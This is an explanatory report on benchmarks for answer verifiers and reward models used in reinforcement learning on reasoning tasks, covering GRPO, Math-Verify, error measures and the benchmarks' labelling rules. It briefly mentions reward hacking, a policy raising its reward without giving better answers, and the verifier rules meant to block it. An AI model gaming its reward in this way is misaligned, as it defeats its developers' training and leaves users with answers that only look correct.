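# Benchmarks for answer verifiers and reasoning reward models since 2025

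## What does an answer verifier do, and how can it be wrong?

An answer verifier is a program or language model that decides whether a response to a question is correct. It usually compares the response with a reference answer, which the dataset's makers take as correct. Researchers use verifiers to grade models on mathematics and science tests. They also use them in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. The verifier's verdict is the reward in this training, so a mistake matters more than it does on a test, because it changes the model and not just its score. Since 2025, several research groups have published benchmarks that test the verifiers themselves, including two unrelated ones named VerifyBench.

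### One round of training

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for training language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, used a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences how to score responses. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function. In *Tulu 3*, a correct response earned 10 points and any other response earned 0. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, then trained its reasoning model R1 with such rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, credits R1 with making the approach popular.

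One round of training might use a question that the AI company Hugging Face gives as typical of a hard mathematics test. The question defines an operation, written #, that combines two real numbers under three rules: combining a number with 0 leaves it unchanged, the order of the two numbers doesn't matter, and raising the first number by 1 raises the result by the second number plus 1. The task is to find 11 # 5. The reference answer is 71, because 0 # 5 is 5 and each of the eleven steps from 0 to 11 adds 6. The policy, which is the model being trained, writes eight responses, which differ because sampling is partly random. If two of them end in 71 and six end in something else, the verifier gives the two a reward of 1 and the six a reward of 0.

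Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), turns these rewards into "advantages", which measure how much better each response did than its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Here the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm then makes the policy more likely to produce the correct responses and less likely to produce the wrong ones. A cap limits the size of each update, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy of the model. The process then repeats with new questions. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled 16. GRPO takes its baseline from the group, which requires less computation than the older algorithm PPO, which trains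 a second network about as large as the policy to estimate the baseline.

If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even with a perfect verifier.

If one of the two correct responses gives its answer as "seventy-one" and the verifier rejects it, the group average drops to 0.125. The other correct response gets +2.65, and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong responses, so training pushes the policy away from a correct solution. If the verifier instead accepts both correct responses and one wrong one, all three get +1.29, and training reinforces the wrong response as strongly as the correct ones. No later step in the algorithm catches either error. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

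### What the verifier has to go on

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) separates two types of reward by their inputs. A reference-based reward is a function R(question, reference, response), and a reference-free reward is a function R(question, response). Scoring without a reference can be much harder. With a reference, the scoring model mostly has to check whether the response's answer means the same thing as the reference. Without one, it has to know enough mathematics or physics to tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one.

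The reference answer may be wrong or incomplete. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4% were correct, because the reference answers were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. The intended reward also usually depends only on the final answer, so a response that reaches the correct answer, 71, through faulty algebra counts as correct.

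Verifiers that use a reference come in three kinds. A rule-based verifier is code that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference by parsing, algebra or string matching. DeepSeek-AI used this kind for R1's mathematics and had the model put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that code could find it. The company avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to raise its reward without giving better answers. However, someone has to write all the rules in advance, and they may well miss matches that a person would see at once. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 0.5π against 90° and "3 hours" against "180 minutes".

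A general LLM judge is a general-purpose language model, such as GPT-4o, prompted to give a verdict. It handles differences in units and wording far better than a script does, but it can also accept answers it should reject. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) tested several checkers on the same answers. One strict script rejected the correct answer f(x) = 2x because it was in a box. OpenAI's o3, acting as judge, accepted that answer but also gave credit for sets of solutions that were only partly right.

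A trained verifier is a language model fine-tuned on examples of correct and incorrect verdicts. The best-known ones in this report are xVerify and CompassVerifier. Trained verifiers can be small enough to run throughout another model's training.

Developers also combine these kinds of verifier. In the hybrid that Huang and colleagues tested, a language model checks only the responses that the rules rejected. The hybrid accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct responses than rules alone did, and more than 98% of the responses it accepted were still correct. Because the model can only turn rejections into acceptances, it can correct the rules' wrongful rejections but not their wrongful acceptances, and it may add wrongful acceptances of its own.

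### How Math-Verify checks an answer

Math-Verify is a widely used rule-based verifier from Hugging Face. The documentation of Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* describes three steps.

The first is extraction, in which the program searches the response with a series of text patterns, from the most specific answer format to the loosest. If a pattern matches several times, the program tries the last match first, which makes sense because final answers tend to come at the end. It keeps the first candidate that it can convert into a mathematical expression. The patterns for LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics, match only notation between proper delimiters.

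Next, the program parses the candidate. It cleans up the text, for example by changing "10 cm" to 10, "10%" to 0.1 and "x = 1" to 1, and by repairing fractions with missing braces. It then uses a grammar to translate the result into an object in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra.

The last step is comparison, which starts with quick tests. The program checks whether the two strings are identical after clean-up, whether the expressions are the same apart from order, like a + b and b + a, and whether two numbers agree within a set precision, as 0.333333 and 1/3 do. If none of these tests finds a match, the program subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies. If the difference is zero, they match. This test matches x(x + 1) with x² + x, a pair that NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to building verifiers, uses to show why comparing strings is not enough. Sets, matrices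 and inequalities have their own tests.

If a response to the question above ends in the LaTeX fraction 142/2, Math-Verify extracts it, parses it, and finds that it equals 71. If the response ends in "seventy-one" instead, the patterns don't match the word and may extract another number from earlier in the text.

In *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), Hugging Face used a new checker, Math-Verify, to re-grade all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard on a test of 1,324 hard problems. The average score rose by 4.66 points. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores, because they typically put answers in a box and the old checker could not read boxes. Higher scores alone do not prove better checking, since a checker that accepted every answer would raise scores the most. But the failures Hugging Face lists are clear errors. For example, the old checker found no answer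 in "Concluding he has 5 cars" when the 5 was in a box.

Some of Math-Verify's rejections are deliberate. It accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but by default it rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. This prevents a policy asked to solve an inequality from being rewarded for copying it from the question. For training, Hugging Face also recommends turning off some of the repairs to broken LaTeX, so that the policy has to write valid notation. A correct answer in malformed notation may then receive no reward.

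The name "Math-Verify" therefore doesn't identify one specific checker. Kydlíček's *HuggingFace library for verifying mathematical answers* (2025) went from version 0.1.0 in January 2025 to 0.9.0 in January 2026, and every version has settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. So two papers that both report a "rule-based baseline" may have used quite different checkers.

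### Measuring the errors

A verifier can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a correct response that it rejects. The usual measures combine these errors differently:

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.
- Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct.
- Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts.
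- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are.

Precision is the hardest of these measures to interpret because it depends on the responses as well as the verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones, and we run it on two batches of 1,000 responses.

| | 100 correct, 900 wrong | 600 correct, 400 wrong |
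|---|---|---|
| Correct responses accepted | 95 | 570 |
| Wrong responses accepted (false positives) | 45 | 20 |
| Correct responses rejected (false negatives) | 5 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 68% | 97% |
| F1 | 79% | 96% |

The verifier is the same in both columns. But in the first batch almost a third of the responses it rewards are wrong, simply because there were so many wrong responses for it to slip on. A policy that faces questions far above its level is in this position. As the policy improves, precision rises without anyone touching the verifier, and false negatives come to outnumber false positives. Accuracy shows none of this. It can also flatter a useless verifier: one that rejected everything would score 90% on the first batch. (Youden's index, the acceptance rate on correct responses minus the acceptance rate on wrong ones, does not depend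 on the mix, and is 0.90 for both batches.)

Verifiers tend to err more in one direction, either rejecting correct responses or accepting wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based verifiers on answers to mathematics problems and found precision above 99% but an average recall of only 86%, so the verifiers rejected about one correct response in seven. Recall was lower on harder datasets and for responses from stronger models. GPT-4o supplied the labels for that comparison, and the researchers checked 1,000 of them against human judgments and found close agreement. Model-based verifiers tend to err towards accepting wrong responses. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, on 500 problems from the MATH dataset, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while an LLM verifier produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. In another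 study, however, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

The survey also cites an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. That figure is a share of the rejected responses, not of all correct responses, so calculating the checker's recall would also require knowing how many correct responses it accepted.

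### Labelling one response or ranking several

Benchmarks test verifiers and reward models in two ways, which Yan and colleagues set out formally. The reference-based benchmarks use the labelling design, in which each item has a question, a reference answer, a single response and a label of correct or incorrect, normally assigned by human annotators. The verifier judges each response, and its accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the labels. If the verifier produces a score on a scale, the tester first picks a cut-off that converts the score to correct or incorrect.

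In the ranking design, each item contains a question and two or more responses, one of which is better than the rest. With two responses, accuracy is the share of items in which the better response gets the higher score. Benchmarks for reference-free reward models generally use this design because each model scores on its own scale. A 3.2 from one model isn't comparable to a 0.7 from another, so these benchmarks compare which response each model ranks highest.

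The two designs can rate the same model differently. Suppose a reward model gives every correct response 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8. It ranks every pair correctly, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it also accepts every wrong response. It would still be of some use in GRPO, which only compares scores within a group, because 0.9 is above the average of any group that contains both correct and wrong responses. On hard questions, though, all eight responses in a group may be wrong. A verifier that rejects all eight leaves the policy unchanged, but a reward model whose scores for them vary even slightly will put at least one above the average, and GRPO will reinforce it.

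## What do the reference-based benchmarks contain, and how were they built?

The reference-based benchmarks differ mostly in which responses their makers kept. Some makers sampled broadly, while others kept only the responses that existing verifiers disagreed about. Yan and colleagues made two of the six sets in the table below. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) also called their benchmark *VerifyBench*, so the table labels each VerifyBench with its first author's name. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VerifierBench alongside a trained verifier named CompassVerifier, and *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VAR (Verify Answer for Reasoning) alongside a trained verifier named xVerify.

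| Set | Items | Subjects or question types | Source of responses | Selection rule | Who set the labels | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench (Yan) | 2,000 | General, logical and mathematical reasoning | 22 models | One correct and one wrong response per question | Four annotators and two meta-annotators | 50% |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 1,000 | Same as above | 18 models, 15 of them in the final set | Five judges split three to two | Same six people | 29% |
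| VerifyBench (Li) | 3,989 | Mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology | QwQ-32B only | Experts chose hard questions | Two annotators and a reviewer per item | 45% |
| VerifierBench | 2,817 | General reasoning, mathematics, knowledge, science | 53 models | Models still disagreed after two rounds of voting | Human annotators | 39% (another 7% are invalid) |
| VAR test set | 6,122 | Multiple choice, mathematics, short answer, classification | 15 models | Sample from the same pool as the training data, plus rewritten items | GPT-4o twice, then human annotators | – |
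| VAR generalisation set | 6,468 | Same as above | 19 models | Datasets absent from the training data, plus rewritten items | GPT-4o twice, then human annotators | – |

### VerifyBench (Yan)

Yan and colleagues took questions and reference answers from 41 datasets, one of which they had collected themselves. Four cover general reasoning, 21 cover logic and 16 cover mathematics. Together they supplied about 123,000 questions. Two mathematics collections gave 20,000 each, while the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition, gave 30 each. The researchers used both the training and the test portions of these datasets, so a model acting as verifier may well have seen some of the questions before. This matters less than it would in a test of problem solving, because the verifier gets the reference answer anyway.

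Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general model from Meta, sorted the questions by answer type: a number, a mathematical expression, a choice among options, or a string of words. The researchers dropped proofs and open-ended questions, which fit none of these types, and drew 2,000 questions of each type. Then 22 models answered each of the 8,000 questions once, producing 176,000 responses. The models ranged from Gemma 3 1B, a very small model from Google, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

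Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then gave every response a provisional label. For each question, the researchers randomly picked two responses that Llama had accepted and two that it had rejected, and sent all four to human annotators. Unless Llama misjudged some responses, this excluded questions that all 22 models answered correctly or all answered incorrectly, so the benchmark leans towards questions that some models from 2024 and early 2025 could answer and others couldn't.

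The human labels showed that Llama's errors had left the set unbalanced in both answer types and correctness, so the researchers cut it to 250 questions per answer type, with exactly one correct and one wrong response per question. Of the 2,000 items, 1,098 cover mathematics, 498 logic and 404 general reasoning. No model wrote more than 7.4% of the responses.

The even split has a convenient consequence. A verifier that accepts everything scores 50%, and so does one that rejects everything. Accuracy is then the plain average of the acceptance rate on correct responses and the rejection rate on wrong ones, so Youden's index follows directly from it:

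J = 2 × accuracy − 1

Because this benchmark is split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, an accuracy of 95% means a J of 0.90, whether the verifier's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. This conversion does not hold for the other sets in the table. The even split also lets researchers reuse each question as a ranking item to test reference-free reward models.

Balancing the benchmark makes it less realistic. Yan and colleagues say they wanted to imitate the conditions of reinforcement learning, and the questions do come from datasets used for it. But no training run produces equal numbers of correct and wrong responses, or an equal split of answers among numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options and strings.

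### VerifyBench-Hard

For the harder set, Yan and colleagues went back to the larger pool of questions and collected about 1.45 million responses from 18 open models, roughly 80,000 per model. They left out closed models because so many responses would have cost too much. There were also too many to label by hand, so they used disagreement between models to find the difficult ones.

Five models judged each response: Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B. The researchers kept only the responses on which the judges split three to two. They selected 2,000 of these, spread across subjects and source datasets, and sent them to the annotators. After they removed unsuitable items, 1,000 responses to 945 different questions remained.

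That last cut removed half of the disputed items as unfit for a benchmark, so judges may often disagree because of a flaw in the question or the reference answer, rather than because the response is hard to read.

The panel's make-up is also a problem. It has three Qwen models and two Llama models, so a three-to-two split can mean only that the two families disagreed. The paper does not report how many such splits there were. It describes the five models as top performers on the first benchmark, but Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored only 83.25% there, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 92%. Some of the "hard" items may therefore be hard only for the weaker judges.

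Of the 1,000 responses, 291 are correct and 709 are wrong. Yan and colleagues attribute this imbalance to larger models being more likely to accept wrong answers than to reject correct ones. They may be right, but the imbalance could also arise if most responses in the original pool were wrong. Suppose the pool held 1,000 correct responses and 3,000 wrong ones, and the judges split on 5% of each. The disputed set would then contain 50 correct responses and 150 wrong ones, making it 75% wrong even with unbiased judges. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require knowing how many of the 1.45 million responses were correct, but nobody labelled them.

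The selection also changed the mix of responses. Only 15 of the 18 models have responses in the set. Gemma 3 1B has the most, with 123, while Gemma 3 12B has just 7. DeepSeek-R1 and all the closed models are absent. About one in six responses comes from QwQ-32B or a 32B model distilled from R1, the two models in the set that write long chains of reasoning. The set therefore provides less evidence than the word "Hard" suggests about how a verifier handles the output of a strong reasoning model.

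The mix of answer types also changed. The items include 430 multiple-choice questions and only 88 mathematical expressions, so multiple-choice questions count almost five times as much toward a verifier's score. Whichever label the annotators chose for an item, two or three of the five judges had been wrong about it, which affects how those models' scores should be interpreted.

### What the annotators saw

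Six people labelled both sets. Yan and colleagues list the four main annotators as an undergraduate, two master's students and a master's graduate, with five months to a year of experience in research on language-model reasoning. Two doctoral students with about a year of experience, one specialising in mathematics and the other in logic, settled disagreements as meta-annotators. All the annotators had an hour of video training and written instructions.

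At least two annotators labelled each item. If they agreed, their label became final; otherwise, a meta-annotator looked at both labels and decided. An item was removed if any annotator skipped it or marked it as invalid.

For VerifyBench, the page showed annotators the question, the reference answer and four responses, with Llama's verdict on each response already filled in. Annotators were told to check each verdict and correct it if it was wrong. The one important difference for VerifyBench-Hard was that the page showed no machine verdict.

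Showing annotators Llama's verdict first invites anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already been given. The workload makes this more of a worry. Four responses to each of 8,000 questions come to 32,000 responses, and labelling each one twice would mean about 16,000 verdicts per annotator, while agreeing with Llama takes no effort. Double labelling does not help much, because both annotators saw the same verdict. If both missed an error by Llama, they agreed with each other, and the item never reached a meta-annotator.

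Still, the published results suggest that the annotators did not simply accept Llama's verdicts. If they had, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct would have scored close to perfect on the finished benchmark, and better judges would have been marked wrong wherever they corrected its mistakes. Instead, Llama's verdicts differ from the final labels on about 335 of the 2,000 items, while Qwen3-32B's differ on only 84. (Llama's verdicts in the later test may not match its original labels exactly, but they are unlikely to differ much.) Llama's verdicts could still have swayed annotators when they were unsure, which is where a small bias is hardest to see. Such a bias would favour verifiers that make the same mistakes as Llama.

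The annotators for VerifyBench-Hard had to judge the responses themselves, which is the better design, especially for responses on which five models had disagreed. But Yan and colleagues do not report how often annotators agreed with each other on either set, so there is no direct estimate of how many labels are wrong.

### VerifierBench

Liu and colleagues also selected by disagreement, but in two rounds and from a wider range of responses. They used OpenCompass, an open framework for running models on tests, to collect 1,325,293 responses from 53 models on 16 datasets. They varied the prompts, some of which included worked examples, and kept abnormal output such as responses that break off or repeat themselves endlessly.

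In the first round, three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct (7B, 14B and 32B) judged every response without writing out their reasoning. On three mathematics datasets, the rule-based checker Math-Verify also judged the responses. If all the judgments of a response agreed, the researchers treated it as trivial and removed it.

The second round used one larger model, DeepSeek-V3, with several different prompts that asked it to reason before giving a verdict. Responses whose verdicts matched went into the pool of training data for CompassVerifier. No single prompt worked for every dataset, so the researchers added a further round with tailored prompts for some of them. For example, a set of factual questions in Chinese needed prompts in Chinese.

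A script removed duplicates from the remaining responses, and DeepSeek-V3 flagged proofs, open-ended questions and incomplete reference answers. Annotators then labelled about 5,000 responses as correct, incorrect or invalid, and wrote down their reasons. Most of the disputed responses turned out to be incorrect. The researchers removed near-duplicates among the incorrect responses to even out the labels, so the share of correct responses is partly their choice. The final set has 2,817 items (1,092 correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid), about one in 470 of the responses originally collected.

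Liu and colleagues, like Yan and colleagues, take the surplus of wrong responses as a sign that language models accept responses too readily. In both cases, the surplus also depends on how many wrong responses entered the pool. Liu and colleagues do not report how many annotators labelled each item, how often the annotators agreed, or whether they saw the models' votes.

The filter removes questions whose answers are very easy to check, even when the questions themselves are difficult. The surviving items include 14 from GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers, and 3 from AIME 2024, which is much harder but also has whole-number answers. (AIME had only 30 questions to begin with.) Another 639 come from BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks, and 395 from KOR-Bench, which tests whether models can apply unfamiliar rules.

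Selecting by disagreement discards every response on which the voters agree, including those on which they are all wrong. If each of the three Qwen models independently misjudged 10% of responses, all three would be wrong about one response in a thousand. That is about 1,300 responses in this collection, or nearly half the size of the finished benchmark. Models of one family that learned from similar data probably share more errors than that. The second round has the same weakness, and if DeepSeek-V3 makes the same error under different prompts, that error also becomes a training label.

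It's hard to see an alternative that wouldn't require much more labelling, though. A random sample of 2,817 responses would be mostly easy cases, and it would need to be far larger to contain as many difficult ones. Labelling a small random sample of the unanimous verdicts by hand would at least show roughly how many errors the filter had removed.

Eight of the 14 datasets with items in VerifierBench's final set are also among the 41 that Yan and colleagues used, and they supply 54% of its items. Liu and colleagues made sure that no test item appears in CompassVerifier's training data, but they sorted the annotators' reasons into more than 30 recurring error patterns and built those patterns into the training. Unlike the other verifiers, CompassVerifier was therefore trained specifically on the types of mistake that the benchmark tests.

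### VerifyBench (Li)

Li and colleagues made their benchmark difficult by choosing hard questions, and did not filter the responses. A team with backgrounds in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology chose about 1,000 questions per subject by hand. They looked for multi-step reasoning problems from university courses or from national and international competitions. Reviewers who had or were working towards graduate degrees checked the questions in two rounds for ambiguous wording, irrelevant content and problems that were too simple.

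All 3,989 responses come from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen team. They average 4,553 tokens (words or pieces of words) and contain many passages in which the model expresses doubt and starts again, so a verifier has to find the final answer among several abandoned ones. The researchers prompted QwQ-32B to put its final answer in a box, which also let them test verifiers on the contents of the box alone.

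With responses from a single model, differences in writing style between models can't affect the comparison between subjects. But the results give little evidence of how a verifier would handle other models' responses. A verifier that happens to suit QwQ-32B's style will look better than it is, and this is less of a risk when the responses come from 22 or 53 models.

Two annotators labelled each item and an independent reviewer checked it. The researchers then drew 200 questions from each subject for a second check by two annotators. The annotators discussed disputed cases with the team that wrote the guidelines, and the outcomes were added to the guidelines as examples.

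Li and colleagues report agreement between annotators of 0.88 to 0.92, without naming the measure beside the figure. If it is the share of items on which two annotators agreed, they disagreed on 8% to 12%. If it is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, they disagreed on about 4% to 6%, given that 45% of the labels are "correct". This disagreement sets a rough limit on how finely the benchmark can separate good verifiers. The other VerifyBench has no published agreement figure.

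The published scores seem to rest on fewer items than the full 3,989. The paper reports recall to two decimal places, and every biology recall figure in its two main tables matches a whole number divided by 112, which suggests that 112 of the scored biology responses were correct. The same reasoning gives 362 correct responses in mathematics, 343 in chemistry and 876 in physics, and these counts reproduce nearly all of the overall recall figures. The accuracy figures fit about 250 biology items rather than 1,000. That would make about 3,240 scored items in total, with correct responses making up 52%.

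The paper does not state these counts, which are inferred from rounded percentages. If they are right, QwQ-32B answered only 36% of the mathematics questions correctly but 88% of the physics questions, so a verifier that accepted every physics response would be 88% accurate on that subject. The physics questions may be expert-level for people, but they were not very hard for QwQ-32B.

### VAR and SCI-VerifyBench

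VAR contains the training data for xVerify and two test sets. Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 responses by having 19 models answer questions from 24 datasets. They used eight kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included five worked examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and required an answer format. The responses from each model therefore include both answers in a required format, such as "The answer is B", and rambling ones.

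They divided the pool into training, test and generalisation sets, a split the other benchmarks did not need. The test set has 5,194 responses from the same 15 models and 17 datasets as the training data. The generalisation set has 5,366 responses by 19 models on the seven remaining datasets. Four of those models, including QwQ-32B, are not in the training data. A verifier that had only learned patterns specific to its training sources should do well on the test set but worse on the generalisation set.

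GPT-4o labelled every response in VAR twice, with a different prompt each time. People then labelled all of the test and generalisation sets. For the 36,941 training responses, they checked only the more difficult mathematics problems and the cases where GPT-4o's two labels differed. This takes much less human work, but it misses any error GPT-4o made both times outside those mathematics problems. Selection by disagreement leaves the same gap in VerifierBench, although in VAR it affects only the training data.

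The researchers made both test sets harder by augmentation, creating new items from existing ones, rather than by filtering for items on which verifiers disagree. For multiple-choice questions, they replaced the option letters with Arabic or Roman numerals, or added and removed irrelevant options. For mathematics, they had GPT-4o write three to five equivalent versions of either the reference answer or the final answer in a response.

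They also altered the sentence that states the final answer. They combined 20 wordings, 18 ways of wrapping the answer in symbols and 5 ways of separating it from the text before it, for more than 1,000 patterns. "The answer is B" might become "The most appropriate answer is B", with or without a box around the letter. Augmentation raised the test set to 6,122 items and the generalisation set to 6,468, so about one item in six is rewritten.

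The researchers know the label in advance because a correct answer rewritten in an equivalent form is still correct. This lets them test a verifier on unusual notation without waiting for a model to produce it. But if GPT-4o loses a sign or rounds a number while rewriting, a wrong answer enters the set labelled as correct. The researchers do not mention a second round of human labelling for the new items in their account of the augmentation.

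SCI-VerifyBench, also from 2025, applies the same idea to science. It starts from real responses and adds equivalence transformations specific to each science, because the sciences differ in what counts as the same answer. In chemistry, "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" are the same substance, though no rule of algebra connects them, and in physics the same length can be given in centimetres or metres. These items are good at exposing a verifier that rejects correct answers in unfamiliar notation. They are less informative about how often models use such notation in practice, because the benchmark's designers chose how much of it to include.

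## How do the benchmarks label equivalent answers and awkward formats?

If the reference answer is 2√2 and a response gives √8, the response is correct for most purposes but wrong if the question asked for the simplest form. Benchmark makers have to settle cases like this before their labels mean much, and they do so in different ways. For VerifierBench, Liu and colleagues published 35 patterns that describe recurring cases and the label each should get. Li and colleagues published a shorter set of criteria, with extra rules for each science. Chen and colleagues, who made xVerify and VAR, gave a formal definition of equivalence. Yan and colleagues published some labelled examples and a prompt for language models acting as judges, but their written instructions to annotators contain no rules on equivalence.

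### Types of answer

Whether two answers count as the same depends on the type of answer. Yan and colleagues divide answers into four types with 18 subtypes.

| Type | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Numeric values | Integers; numbers with constants, such as 2π; fractions, decimals and ratios; numbers with roots; complex numbers; angles; numbers in a base other than ten; several values in no particular order |
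| Expressions | Formulas; equations; intervals; sets; matrices and vectors |
| Multiple choice | One correct option; several correct options; a fixed set of states, such as true or false |
| Strings | A specific word or phrase; free wording, compared by meaning |

Some of these subtypes set rules for which answers are equivalent. For example, if a question has the subtype "several values in no particular order", then "1 and −2" is the same answer as "−2 and 1". The two string subtypes separate answers that require a particular word from answers that a response can paraphrase.

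Liu and colleagues sort answers into seven types: multiple choice (891 items), sequences (468), numbers (434), short text (354), formulas (343), questions with several parts (281) and yes-or-no answers (46). Sequences and multi-part questions make up over a quarter of VerifierBench, but the taxonomy used in VerifyBench-Hard has no type for either. When a VerifyBench-Hard question asks for a list of words in alphabetical order, the answer counts as a string. Scores on "strings" in VerifyBench-Hard and "short text" in VerifierBench therefore don't cover the same tasks. VAR's four types are based on the format of the question.

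### xVerify's definition of a match

Chen and colleagues define verification as extraction followed by comparison. A response may contain several candidate answers, so extraction scores each one by how well it suits the question and keeps the highest. The comparison then splits both the extracted answer and the reference into a mathematical, a verbal and a symbolic part:

ψ(answer, reference) = 1 if all three parts match, and 0 otherwise

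- The mathematical parts match if they become identical after repairs to small syntax errors, a change to uniform notation, algebraic simplification and conversion to consistent units.
- The verbal parts match if a measure of their similarity in meaning reaches a threshold, τ.
- The symbolic parts match if they become identical after the removal of differences in character encoding, font and naming, such as "alpha" for α.

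This definition describes the verdict xVerify should reach, not how it reaches one. xVerify is a language model trained on verdicts by GPT-4o and human annotators, so nobody had to choose a value for τ. The definition is also hard to take literally. The paper gives "one hundred" and 100 as an equivalent pair that rule-based tools miss, but one is verbal and the other mathematical, so comparing them part by part finds no match.

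A bigger gap is that ψ doesn't use the question when it compares the answer with the reference. The question affects only which candidate counts as the final answer. Suppose the question is "Simplify (x² − 1)/(x − 1)" and the reference is x + 1. A response that copies the expression from the question matches the reference after algebraic simplification, even though the response hasn't simplified anything.

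### The rules side by side

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by making many of their patterns depend on the question. For example, they accept an unsimplified formula unless the question asks for simplification, and one of several acceptable answers unless it asks for all of them. The table lists each group's published rules, with a dash where there is none. The entries for VerifyBench (Yan) come from its judge prompt, taxonomy and examples.

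| Case | VerifierBench | VerifyBench (Li) | VerifyBench (Yan) | xVerify's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different units | Accept if equal after conversion | Accept valid conversions | Ignore units | Convert, then compare |
| Rounding | Reject extra decimals that round differently | – | Ignore approximation | No tolerance stated |
| Unsimplified formula | Accept, unless the question asks for simplification | Accept if equivalent | Accept if equivalent | Accept if equivalent |
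| Several values in another order | Reject for sequences that need exact order | – | Accept if the values have no order | – |
| Open interval instead of closed | Reject | – | – | Reject, as the forms differ |
| One of several acceptable answers | Accept, unless the question asks for all | – | – | – |
| Multi-part answer | Require every part | – | – | Mathematics, words and symbols must all match |
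| Right option letter, wrong option text | Reject | – | – | Reject if the reference includes the text |
| Correct result, then a wrong final answer | Reject | Reject | Reject | Depends on which answer extraction selects |
| Truncated or endlessly repetitive | Invalid | – | – | – |

Cases marked with a dash may still have come up. Annotators had to label every response, so they used their own judgment where there was no rule. Li and colleagues more or less say so, since one of their criteria asks for an overall judgment based on the question, the reference and its explanation, and the response.

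Their rules for individual sciences are more specific. In chemistry, annotators accept both systematic and common names, and different ways of writing a reaction equation. In biology, they accept technical, everyday and Latin terms as long as the biology is right. Another criterion treats "a" and "A" as the same answer, which is sensible for option letters but would be a mistake in genetics, where AA and aa are different genotypes. The annotators presumably noticed this, but a verifier that learned the rule as written might accept one genotype in place of the other.

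The groups also differ on whether to judge the reasoning as well as the final answer. VerifierBench and VerifyBench (Yan) both use judge prompts with instructions to ignore errors in the working and compare only final answers. Li and colleagues tell annotators to consider intermediate steps and to give priority to "correctness of logic and final answer" over differences in language. They don't say what to do when the logic is wrong and the final answer is right. The responses in their benchmark average thousands of tokens, so such cases are probably common enough to matter.

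### One question, five responses

Suppose a question asks for a speed in metres per second and the reference answer is 2.5 m/s. Applying the published rules to five responses gives the following verdicts.

| Response | VerifierBench | VerifyBench (Li) | VerifyBench (Yan) | xVerify's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5/2" | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct, if the unit can be missing |
| "9 km/h" | Unclear | Probably correct | Unclear | Correct |
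| "2.5" | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct, if the unit can be missing |
| "about 3" | Incorrect | Probably incorrect | Unclear | Incorrect |
| Derives 2.5 but boxes 25 | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect, if extraction selects 25 |

"5/2" and "2.5" are the easy cases. The question fixes the unit, so a bare number means metres per second, and no instruction rules out fractions or decimals. Only the prompt from Yan and colleagues explicitly allows a missing unit, but an annotator would be very unlikely to object to one.

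If the reference answer is 2.5 m/s, "9 km/h" is the same speed. xVerify's definition accepts it because the units are made consistent before the comparison. The prompt for VerifyBench (Yan) is harder to apply because it tells the judge to ignore units, which leaves 9 against 2.5, but also to accept answers that can be transformed into each other. A judge that ignored units literally would wrongly accept "2.5 km/h".

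Under the same prompt, the judge should ignore "whether or not to approximate" when an answer is given as "about 3". That could allow any amount of rounding, although most judges would probably reject an answer that is off by 20%. VerifierBench's patterns reject numbers that are not equal when calculated.

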